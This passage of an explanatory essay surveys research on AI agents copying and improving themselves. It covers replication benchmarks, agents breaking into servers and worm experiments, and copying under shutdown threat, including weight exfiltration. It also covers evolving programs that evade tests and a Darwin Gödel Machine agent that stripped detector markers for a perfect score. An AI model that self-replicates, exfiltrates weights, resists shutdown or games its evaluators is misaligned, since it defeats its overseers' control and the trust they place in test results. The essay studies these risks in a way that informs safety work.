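RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the process. Its 20 groups of tasks fall into four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The agent is told to do these tasks, so the scores measure its ability to do them rather than how likely it is to try unprompted.

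In the original results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups. This was a "pass@10" score, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of only 6.7 per cent per attempt is enough for a pass@10 score of 50 per cent:

$$1-(1-0.067)^{10}\approx 0.5$$

Whether this number is reassuring depends on the task. An agent can try to install a program ten times without much harm, but a bank might block it after one suspicious application.

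The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives later figures for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute noted that the tasks were simplified and that a real agent would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. It judged the models of the time unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

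### Copying onto machines the agent has to break into

Two studies from 2026 combined some of the stages. One, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), came from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told agents to break into a test server, copy a model and harness onto it, and start the copy. The agents had to find the server's weakness themselves, but the researchers had planted an easy one and given the server no defences.

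The percentages below leave out runs in which the agent refused the task. The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Claude's weights are private, so the Claude agents installed a copy of Qwen instead. Their runs show that a model can carry out the replication process, but not that Claude can copy itself.

| Model running the agent | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the model | Copy responded |
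|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Opus 4 broke into the server every time but almost never produced a working copy, so a test of hacking alone would have badly overstated its ability to replicate. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 had closed most of the gap between breaking in and producing a working copy. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes for GPT-5 to a 33 per cent success rate for GPT-5.4. Because models are improving so quickly, these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

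Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but an agent that refuses to copy itself does not spread. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first server. Counting those refusals, it produced a copy in 7 per cent of runs. Refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however, because Air and colleagues could often get around it by rewording the task, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

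Researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, an agent running Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy kept copying at that rate and there were always more targets, the number of copies would double about every 54 minutes, not much slower than the Code Red worm.

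A successful chain does not guarantee a growing population. If each copy tries $n$ suitable targets and succeeds at each with probability $p$, it leaves $np$ copies on average, and the population tends to grow only if $np>1$. At a success rate of 33 per cent, four targets per copy are enough. In separate tests of the third step in a chain, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 6 of 421 runs, counting refusals as failures. An agent with that success rate would need 71 targets per copy.

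The targets must also have GPUs with enough memory, which few servers on the internet have. The researchers told each agent where its target was, and they think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) removed part of this obstacle in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm around an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, desktop computers and small connected devices. The worm had to find its own targets. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a full copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent its queries to a copy of the model elsewhere.

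In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network. That count includes the partial copies, which stop working if they lose contact with every machine that hosts the model. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations. Averaged over the week, the population doubled roughly every day and a half, far more slowly than in the Palisade demonstration.

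The worm's developers built it to spread, so it did not have to decide to. They gave the model a specialised harness with technical guidance, placed common weaknesses on the machines, and left out features that would hide the worm. The results therefore show what a small model can do with expert preparation on a network with many weaknesses.

This worm can infect a wider range of machines than Slammer could. Slammer relied on one flaw, so a single patch protected a machine completely. The AI worm worked out a separate attack for each target, and in the tests it exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings. Fixing one flaw may therefore leave a machine open to other attacks. But defenders also have more to look for, because transferring a large model and running it on someone else's GPU leaves obvious traces.

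### Copying without an instruction to copy

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test of whether agents copy themselves when nobody tells them to. The test covered 21 model variants, all released by mid-2025. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers under common management. Its instructions were to keep the service available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of running instances fell. An automated process then kept removing instances.

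Eighteen variants started a new instance in at least some runs. Only seven ever completed the task by setting up a separate service that the process did not target. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended reasoning mode, did so in 70 per cent of runs.

Starting more instances is weak evidence of initiative, because it is the standard way to keep a service available and a human engineer with the same instructions would probably do it. The agent also already had access to the cluster and could start a new instance with one command. For private models such as Claude, that command can only have copied the surrounding program, because the weights stayed with the company.

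The surplus copies are more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90 per cent of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80 per cent. One agent set up a stable replacement, saw that the original service was still shrinking, and created another, unnecessary service. The instructions set no limit on the number of instances, but adding one might not have been enough. In the laboratory's earlier experiments, a threat of shutdown could lead models to attempt replication even when it was prohibited, so the cluster has to enforce a limit for it to be reliable.

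Other experiments come closer to unprompted copying. In one scenario from the 2025 Fudan study, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report that it sometimes then copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exported its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

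Researchers set up the threat in each of these cases. The behaviour still matters because agents in ordinary use may also come across plans to replace them, but these cases don't show how often agents would respond by copying themselves. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even though the models' replication skills had improved greatly.

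### What a population of unowned agents would need

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a larger danger it called "rogue replication". It imagined a population of agents that nobody owns or controls, which acquires its own resources and keeps copying itself. To persist and grow, such a population would need income, computing power and a way to avoid shutdown.

Renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs about $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. Each copy would have to earn roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year to run continuously, and a population that earned less would shrink however well it copied itself. Honest work might not bring in enough, because legitimate businesses can run the same model for the same customers, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of the computing. Agents that turned to fraud would face less of this competition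 but would attract investigators.

Agents running on stolen computing power would pay no rent. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The size of the population would then depend on how many vulnerable GPU machines the agents could find and how long they could hold them. Air and colleagues quote a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If the population doubled every 54 minutes, it would run out of suitable machines long before then, so the number of machines limits its size more than the speed of copying does.

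People disagree most about shutdown. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that once a population of self-copying agents is loose on open networks, no single party can stop all of it. That is true, but every machine has an owner who can switch it off, and every cloud provider can close an account. The agents would have to replace copies faster than many separate owners removed them, and keeping copies running was among the models' weakest skills on RepliBench.

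It is also unclear why an agent would start such a population. The lack of spontaneous attempts is a reason to doubt that a model acting alone would do so, but a person could release agents deliberately and instruct them to replicate. That person could use an open-weight model instead of stealing a private one. The UK AI Security Institute put the general gap between open and private models at four to eight months. If the gap has stayed that size and applies to replication, open-weight models should match Opus 4.6's 81 per cent before the end of 2026.

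All the successful copying in these studies took place on machines that researchers had set up or rented. The agents broke into vulnerable servers, installed working models and passed the task on to their copies. None of these researchers reports an agent that found its own targets on the open internet, paid its own costs and survived a serious effort to remove it. Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed test environment in 2026, but Air and colleagues note that it did not copy its weights. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because agents that were good at avoiding shutdown would be hard to find.

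## How copies change and what selection favours

The copies in the Palisade chain all carried the same model weights, so the last one, in India, had the same abilities as the first agent, in Canada. When copies differ in ways they pass on, a population can change even though no single replicator does and nobody intends it. The direction of the change depends on which copies get copied again.

### The conditions for evolution

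The biologist Richard Lewontin gave an influential list of conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. There are three:

- Variation: members of the population differ from one another.
- Heredity: offspring tend to share their parents' differences.
- Differences in copying success: some variants leave more copies than others.

The list does not mention genes or living things. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, argues that evolution can happen in any medium that meets conditions like these. But all the conditions have to hold. Slammer copied itself very successfully, but its copies were identical, so selection had no differences to act on.

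Even a small advantage can take over a population. Suppose a computer has room for a million replicating programs, and each new copy overwrites an existing program picked at random. One variant appears that copies itself 5 per cent faster than the others. In the time the ordinary programs need for 20 doublings, the variant has time for 21. Random overwriting removes both kinds in proportion to their numbers, so the ratio of variants to ordinary programs doubles every 20 doubling times. After $n$ doubling times, the ratio is

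$$r(n)=10^{-6}\cdot 2^{n/20}$$

and the variant's share of the population is $r/(1+r)$.

| Doubling times elapsed | Variant's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.003% |
| 200 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 3% |
| 400 | 51% |
| 500 | 97% |

The table assumes that a lone variant survives early on, when bad luck could wipe it out. The variant then stays rare for a long time, so someone inspecting a small sample after 200 doubling times would probably miss it. It takes about 400 years to reach half the population if the doubling time is one year, as it might be for lunar factories. It takes 15 days at the Palisade agents' doubling time of 54 minutes, and less than an hour at Slammer's 8.5 seconds.

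The limit of a million programs does not prevent this, because one variant can still displace another as long as new copies keep replacing old ones.

Lehman and colleagues describe two ways to set up selection in a computer. In the first, which resembles horse breeding, the researcher writes an evaluator to score each variant, and the system makes new variants from the highest scorers. The evaluator might measure how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. In the second, there is no evaluator; programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that leave the most copies become common. Tierra is the best-known experiment of this kind.

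### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, first described Tierra in print in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Most simulations of evolution at the time ranked candidates by a score the programmer had chosen, then copied the winners. Ray wanted programs that copied themselves, because he thought selection by a fixed score could never be as creative as natural selection.

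He gave them a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, which he called the "soup". Each program had its own simulated processor, and the system ran them all in turn, a little at a time. A program could write only in its own memory and in a second block it had reserved for its offspring. It could read and run code anywhere, including other programs' code. Once the soup was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs. It generally took the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue. To supply variation, the system flipped one random bit for every 10,000 or so instructions it executed, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions the programs copied.

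Random changes almost always break ordinary software, so Ray designed a more forgiving language for Tierra, with only 32 instructions. While programs in most machine languages jump to a numbered address, a Tierra program jumps to the nearest matching pattern of markers, even if that pattern is inside another program.

Tierra's programs could run only on this simulated machine, and the real computer handled them only as data. Ray's most urgent reason for this design was safety. He worried that programs evolving on real hardware might become viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate.

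He started each run with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. It found the markers at its own beginning and end, worked out its length, reserved a block of that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and released the copy. Then it made another. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, the soup held about 375 programs and the reaper became active.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traces one kind to a single flipped bit, which turned the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring could reproduce only near an intact program, whose copying routine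 they found and ran.

The parasites were shorter than their hosts, which gave them an advantage when short programs copied faster. But when parasites became too common, many had no host within reach. Their failed jumps counted as errors, so the reaper deleted them and the hosts recovered. The two populations could keep rising and falling indefinitely.

Other programs evolved in response:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
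|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | With its own routine, while 45-instruction parasites died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Among hosts that resisted the earlier parasite |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and with the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Only next to similar programs |
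| Cheater | 27 | By intercepting processors as social programs passed them along |

The hyper-parasite exploited the parasite's method of copying itself. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite, and the parasites died out.

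The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved to depend on one another. A 61-instruction program could find its own beginning only by jumping to the end of a similar program just before it in memory. This allowed the programs to be shorter, but it also allowed the 27-instruction cheaters to occupy the gaps between them and take over the processors that jumped across. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used for long runs.

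Ray specified the language, the ancestor, the error rates, and the rules for sharing memory and processor time. He could also decide whether the time-sharing rule favoured short programs. He did not score the programs or design the ancestor to be a parasite, a host or a cooperator, but parasitism depended on his rule that let programs run each other's code. Although he had chosen every rule, he told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that he had no idea these types would appear.

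### Why the novelty levels off

Surprises in Tierra later became less frequent. When Ray favoured short programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum length and then stopped shrinking. The minimum was 22 instructions in the best run and 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, against 839 for the ancestor, so it was 5.75 times as efficient. When the settings favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for hundreds of millions of instructions. They then jumped to between about 400 and 800 and, in the runs Ray reported, never settled clearly outside that range.

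After 15 billion instructions, one run contained a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, which saved time on the loop's other steps. Human programmers use the same technique, but it only made the program more efficient at what the ancestor already did.

Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, describes such innovations as "more-of-the-same" and uses von Neumann's design to explain why. In Tierra, the simulator acts as von Neumann's constructor and controller, and each program consists only of the tape for the copier and any extra device. The rules that turn instructions into actions are therefore not on the tape, so mutations cannot change them. Taylor also cites the programs' simple environment. Programs can run one another's code and compete for space and time, but can do little else to each other. They cannot evolve to sense new features of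 their surroundings because there are hardly any to sense.

Later systems have not clearly solved the problem. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) reports that a few models have passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution but produce far less diversity and complexity than nature does. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt the test as well as the models.

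Levelling off acted as a bound that nobody had designed. If Taylor's explanation is right, it happened because the simulated world was too limited. An AI agent with internet access has a far richer environment, so these systems are weak evidence that evolving agents would also level off.

### A limit that programs evolved to evade

Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast evolving programs could copy themselves in Avida, a system similar to Tierra. In Avida, programs that complete certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without faster copying confusing the results. So he had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

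Copying rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, he found that he had been giving every program the same inputs in the test environment. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

He next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the programs met in normal running. This helped, but rates kept rising. Programs now used the randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test and so passing. If it passed, about half of its descendants would gain speed from the task in the main population.

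Testing each mutant more times would not necessarily have solved the problem. If a program performs a task with probability $q$, it appears slow in all $k$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^k$. With ten tests, a program that performs the task half the time passes about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that performs it a tenth of the time passes 35 per cent of the time. The second program gains less speed, but the 5 per cent variant showed that a small gain is enough. More tests would therefore remove the programs that perform the task often and leave those that perform it rarely.

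Measuring copying rates in the main population finally worked. Ofria tracked the rates along each line of descent and deleted any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

The programs could not know they were being tested or intend to deceive anyone. The test caught mutants that copied faster everywhere but missed those that copied faster only outside it, and over many generations the second kind became common. Any limit that relies on a separate test can fail in this way if variants can behave differently inside the test and those that do leave more copies. A company that discards versions of an agent for failing a safety test applies a similar filter. It tests far fewer versions than Ofria's system did, but the agents are much more capable.

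Ofria's solution would be hard to apply to agents spread across other people's computers. He could observe every program in its real environment and delete it immediately, because the whole population ran inside his own simulation.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Tierra and Avida were small, closed worlds. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI development as a whole, including the companies and armed forces that build and use the systems. The argument has three premises.

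The first is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many of them, and they will differ because companies, armed forces and individuals want different things. New systems will resemble older ones because developers reuse code, data and designs or imitate successful rivals, and the conditions require only this resemblance, not exact copying. Some systems will spread more widely than others.

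The second premise is that, under competition, selection will shape AI systems more than developers' intentions do. Hendrycks expects firms to hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and to drop human checks once months have passed without a mistake. He expects firms that hold back to lose to competitors that don't. Once AI systems design their successors, many generations could pass in the time people take to react to one.

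The third is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread less than the killers' genes. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. Animals do cooperate, for instance with relatives or with partners who return favours, but he argues that the mechanisms behind this cooperation are unlikely to make advanced AI systems altruistic towards people.

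Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He argues that a few careful developers would not change this, because their systems would lose to those of less scrupulous developers. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so it will generally perform better. He does not regard the outcome as certain: he allows that global coordination could prevent the competition, and he suggests safeguards, including constraints on what agents may do.

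The first premise is the easiest to accept, because Lewontin's conditions are weak. The third depends on a very broad meaning of "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, tractors that replaced farm workers were also behaving selfishly. Even if selection favours AI systems that are selfish in this sense, it does not follow that they will have no motivation to cooperate with people, which is the conclusion he argues for.

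His own example of web browsers also fits the argument badly. Internet Explorer lost ground to Chrome because it was slow, unstable and insecure. Browsers competed fiercely and came in many versions, and the one people found more useful won.

### Breeding by people and selection by an environment

Browser users were choosing what suited them, much as animal breeders do. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this kind of selection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some leave more puppies than others. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to cover breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody guides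 the process.

They also dispute how closely AI development resembles evolution in the wild. Engineers make large changes on purpose and can partly predict the results. They also borrow ideas from rival systems, so there are no separate lines of descent for selection to work on. This second point is less reassuring than the first, because bacteria also swap genes between lines of descent, which helps antibiotic resistance spread.

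Control over reproduction matters most in their account. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed. Today's AI systems count as domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Their traits therefore depend on what the breeders want and how well the breeders can select for it. This does not make the systems safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

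Breeders can get results they didn't intend, even when their aims are harmless. When Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over, because his test rewarded the speed of the fall. A flawed test like this causes problems for breeders even if no creature resists them.

Boudry and Friederich reply to the objection that a clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They argue that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. Natural selection could explain the deception only if the deception built up over many generations and the designers failed to select against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect this.

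Avida gives a partial reason. Ofria's programs had no goals to hide, yet they twice evolved ways to get past his test while he was trying to stop them. So evasion need not begin with a selfish agent. But the case supports Hendrycks only up to a point. The programs copied themselves in an environment that rewarded speed, and Ofria controlled only a filter on new mutants, so this was not breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Ofria also eventually stopped the evasion.

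Market competition might push people to breed AI systems that none of them would choose. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between firms differs from unguided selection, because customers and developers still decide which products continue. This reply is sound if people can notice and reject a harmful trait. But Hendrycks's lawbreaking agent is designed to hide its harmful trait, and its owner may profit from that trait.

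Both sides agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich say such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates, and selection would then favour whatever helped them spread. Guan's worm, which found its own targets, makes this case less remote than it was in 2023.

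A feral population would still need heritable variation to evolve. Random copying errors would supply little, since computers copy files almost perfectly and error correction can catch most of the mistakes. Variation could also come from people releasing several kinds of agent, or from agents rewriting their own instructions and code and passing on the new versions.

### Evolution that agents direct themselves

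Agents that rewrite their own code also avoid the problem that led Ray to design a special language, because their changes are not random. Such an agent partly directs its own evolution, as a breeder would.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and better-adapted individuals become more common. Lamarckian evolution adds learning that parents pass on to their offspring. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best, and decide how many to try. Lo and Zhao see early versions of this in coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

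Their mathematical model has only two possible actions. Suppose that each generation is either wet or dry, wet ones come up with probability $p$, and every individual has to prepare for one or the other. Only those who prepare for the right conditions reproduce, with $m$ offspring each. If a fraction $f$ of a line of descent prepares for wet conditions, its average growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

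$$I_p(f)=\log m+p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f=p$. If 70 per cent of generations are wet, 70 per cent of individuals should prepare for wet conditions. If all of them did, the line would die out in the first dry generation. The growth lost by choosing a different split is

$$R_p(f)=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

With $p=0.7$, an even split has a loss of 0.082, or about 8 per cent of the population per generation relative to the best split. A 60:40 split has a loss of 0.022, because near the best split, halving the error cuts the loss to roughly a quarter.

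Darwinian evolution requires that some individual already has the right behaviour. If one individual in a million starts with the 70:30 split and the rest have an even split, its descendants need about 170 generations to reach half the population, or about 250 if it is one in a billion. Lamarckian evolution avoids this wait because every individual can learn. Agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three on average, if learning works well enough. On the easiest problems, having ten times as many variants reduces the loss that remains after each generation by a further factor of about 100. On harder problems, the benefit of extra variants levels off.

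This speed helps only if the agent's evaluator is right. If the evaluator wrongly treats the even split as ideal, the agent quickly settles on 50:50 and gets a perfect score, while its line goes on losing 8 per cent per generation. Trying more variants only gets it to the wrong answer sooner. Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this result and conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with agents that direct their own development. Their proof is for a very simple model, and they do not test the result on real agents.

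In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because lines with a better target grow faster. This is reassuring only because the behaviour that produces the most growth counts as the right one in the model. Feral agents might grow most through fraud or by hiding from their overseers, and selection would then favour those behaviours even if the agents had started with a harmless goal.

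## How AI systems rewrite and improve themselves

An AI system that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The strictest rule is to accept only changes that the system can prove are improvements. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, presents a design based on this rule, but nobody has made it practical. Later systems test their changes instead, which is far easier but depends on the quality of the tests.

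### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with a problem-solving program, which need not be a good one. It also has a list of axioms, which are formal statements describing its hardware, its own code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The designers supply a utility function that measures how good an outcome is, for example by the total reward the machine will collect in future. A proof searcher then works systematically through possible rewrites of the machine's code and possible proofs about them.

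The machine makes a rewrite $p$ as soon as it finds a proof that doing so is worthwhile. In simplified form, the proof has to establish that

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{make rewrite } p \text{ now}]\;>\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{keep searching}]$$

where $U$ is the utility. The right-hand side includes the benefit of any better rewrite that further searching might turn up, so the machine never accepts a small gain that would cost it a larger one later. For this reason Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal.

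A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the change would increase its expected utility. This is a very strict bound on self-modification, since it rules out changes made on a hunch or as an experiment. It doesn't make the machine safe, because the proofs depend on the designers' axioms and utility function. If the function counts solved problems and the machine can raise the count by cheating, it may prove that it should rewrite itself to cheat.

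The machine can also remove the bound. In a later survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal. The machine would first have to prove that it was better off without the searcher, but its designers could then no longer rely on proofs to screen later changes.

In practice, almost nothing about a real AI system is provable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, so a tool that helps one agent may confuse another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that predict how a model with billions of weights will behave on problems nobody has set yet.

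Gödel machines also have a limit in principle. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could work with, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine might therefore pass over a helpful rewrite because it can't prove the benefit. Schmidhuber accepts that his guarantees cover only provable improvements. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) he adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is a fair point about proofs, but engineers usually try a change and measure the result instead of first proving that it will help.

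### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine works in the engineers' way. It is a growing population of coding agents, each a harness around a language model that never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and an editor that could replace a file only as a whole. From there, the system repeats a cycle:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at the start holds only the first one.
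2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents on the main benchmark get another 140.
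5. Every new agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

The odds in the second step come from a simple formula. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working offspring gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, in case one of them contains an idea that pays off later. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

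Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of rewriting on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported bugs in real open-source software, and Polyglot consists of smaller programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewriting | 20.0% | 14.0% |
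| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The archive holds only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version the agents still changed, but the agent rewriting them did not improve. It achieved roughly three-fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement came from ordinary trial and error with a fixed rewriter. The remaining 10 or 11 percentage points are evidence that better agents were also better at rewriting. The comparison isn't quite even, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench.

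The scores in the table probably overstate how good the selected agents are, since the system chose them for doing well on these tasks. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, including tasks not used in the search, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent, still a large improvement on the earlier 14.2.

The useful rewrites were features a human programmer might have added. One let the editor replace a single passage instead of a whole file. Others had the agent try a problem several times and ask a model to pick the best answer. Some of these changes also worked with other models. When the researchers swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, scoring 36.8 per cent with the same model, against 35.6 for the original agent. That difference of 1.2 points is very weak evidence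 that the gains generalise, though Zhang and colleagues count it in support.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and just over half of the new agents got past the first ten tasks, so testing probably accounted for most of the cost. The expense gives developers a reason to test less, which matters in a system that relies on tests instead of proofs.

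The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated environments with limited network access) and put time limits on every run. The agents could rewrite their own Python code but not the machine around it. People monitored the scores and code changes, and the archive recorded which agent had made which change. Nobody had to approve a rewrite before the next one began. The researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents from the main runs.

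The language model, the evaluator, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. The researchers did not let agents change the archive or the parent rule because experimenting with the search itself could require vastly more computing. They also did not let agents retrain the model, so no rewrite could take an agent beyond what the existing model could do with better tools and instructions.

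### A perfect score for removing the markers

In a separate experiment, the researchers had the same system work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input included a long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had not run any of them.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the harness insert markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, one for avoiding invented tool calls and one for using tools every time it called the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

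Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress by learning to identify invented results and remove them from the output. Its best member averaged 1.67. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites in its line of descent, without solving the problem. It had replaced the markers the detector looked for with a differently organised record of tool use, so the detector found nothing.

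The edit looked harmless, and a busy reviewer might well have approved it. A comment in the new code described it as a move to a structured format, a routine programming change. Nothing in the edit shows whether the model was trying to defeat the detector or just tidying up, but the effect on the evaluator was the same either way. The researchers caught the edit because they could trace the perfect score to a recorded change and read the code.

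Ofria's evolving programs in Avida also got past a test, but they needed many generations of random mutation, whereas here a language model wrote the evasive change in one step. The researchers saw more of this behaviour when agents could read the checking code, so hiding the detector helped, but it wasn't enough. The agent couldn't access the detector, but its own code produced the record that the detector relied on. An evaluator is only properly fixed if the system can't alter the measurements it uses.

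### A fixed evaluator as a bound and a target

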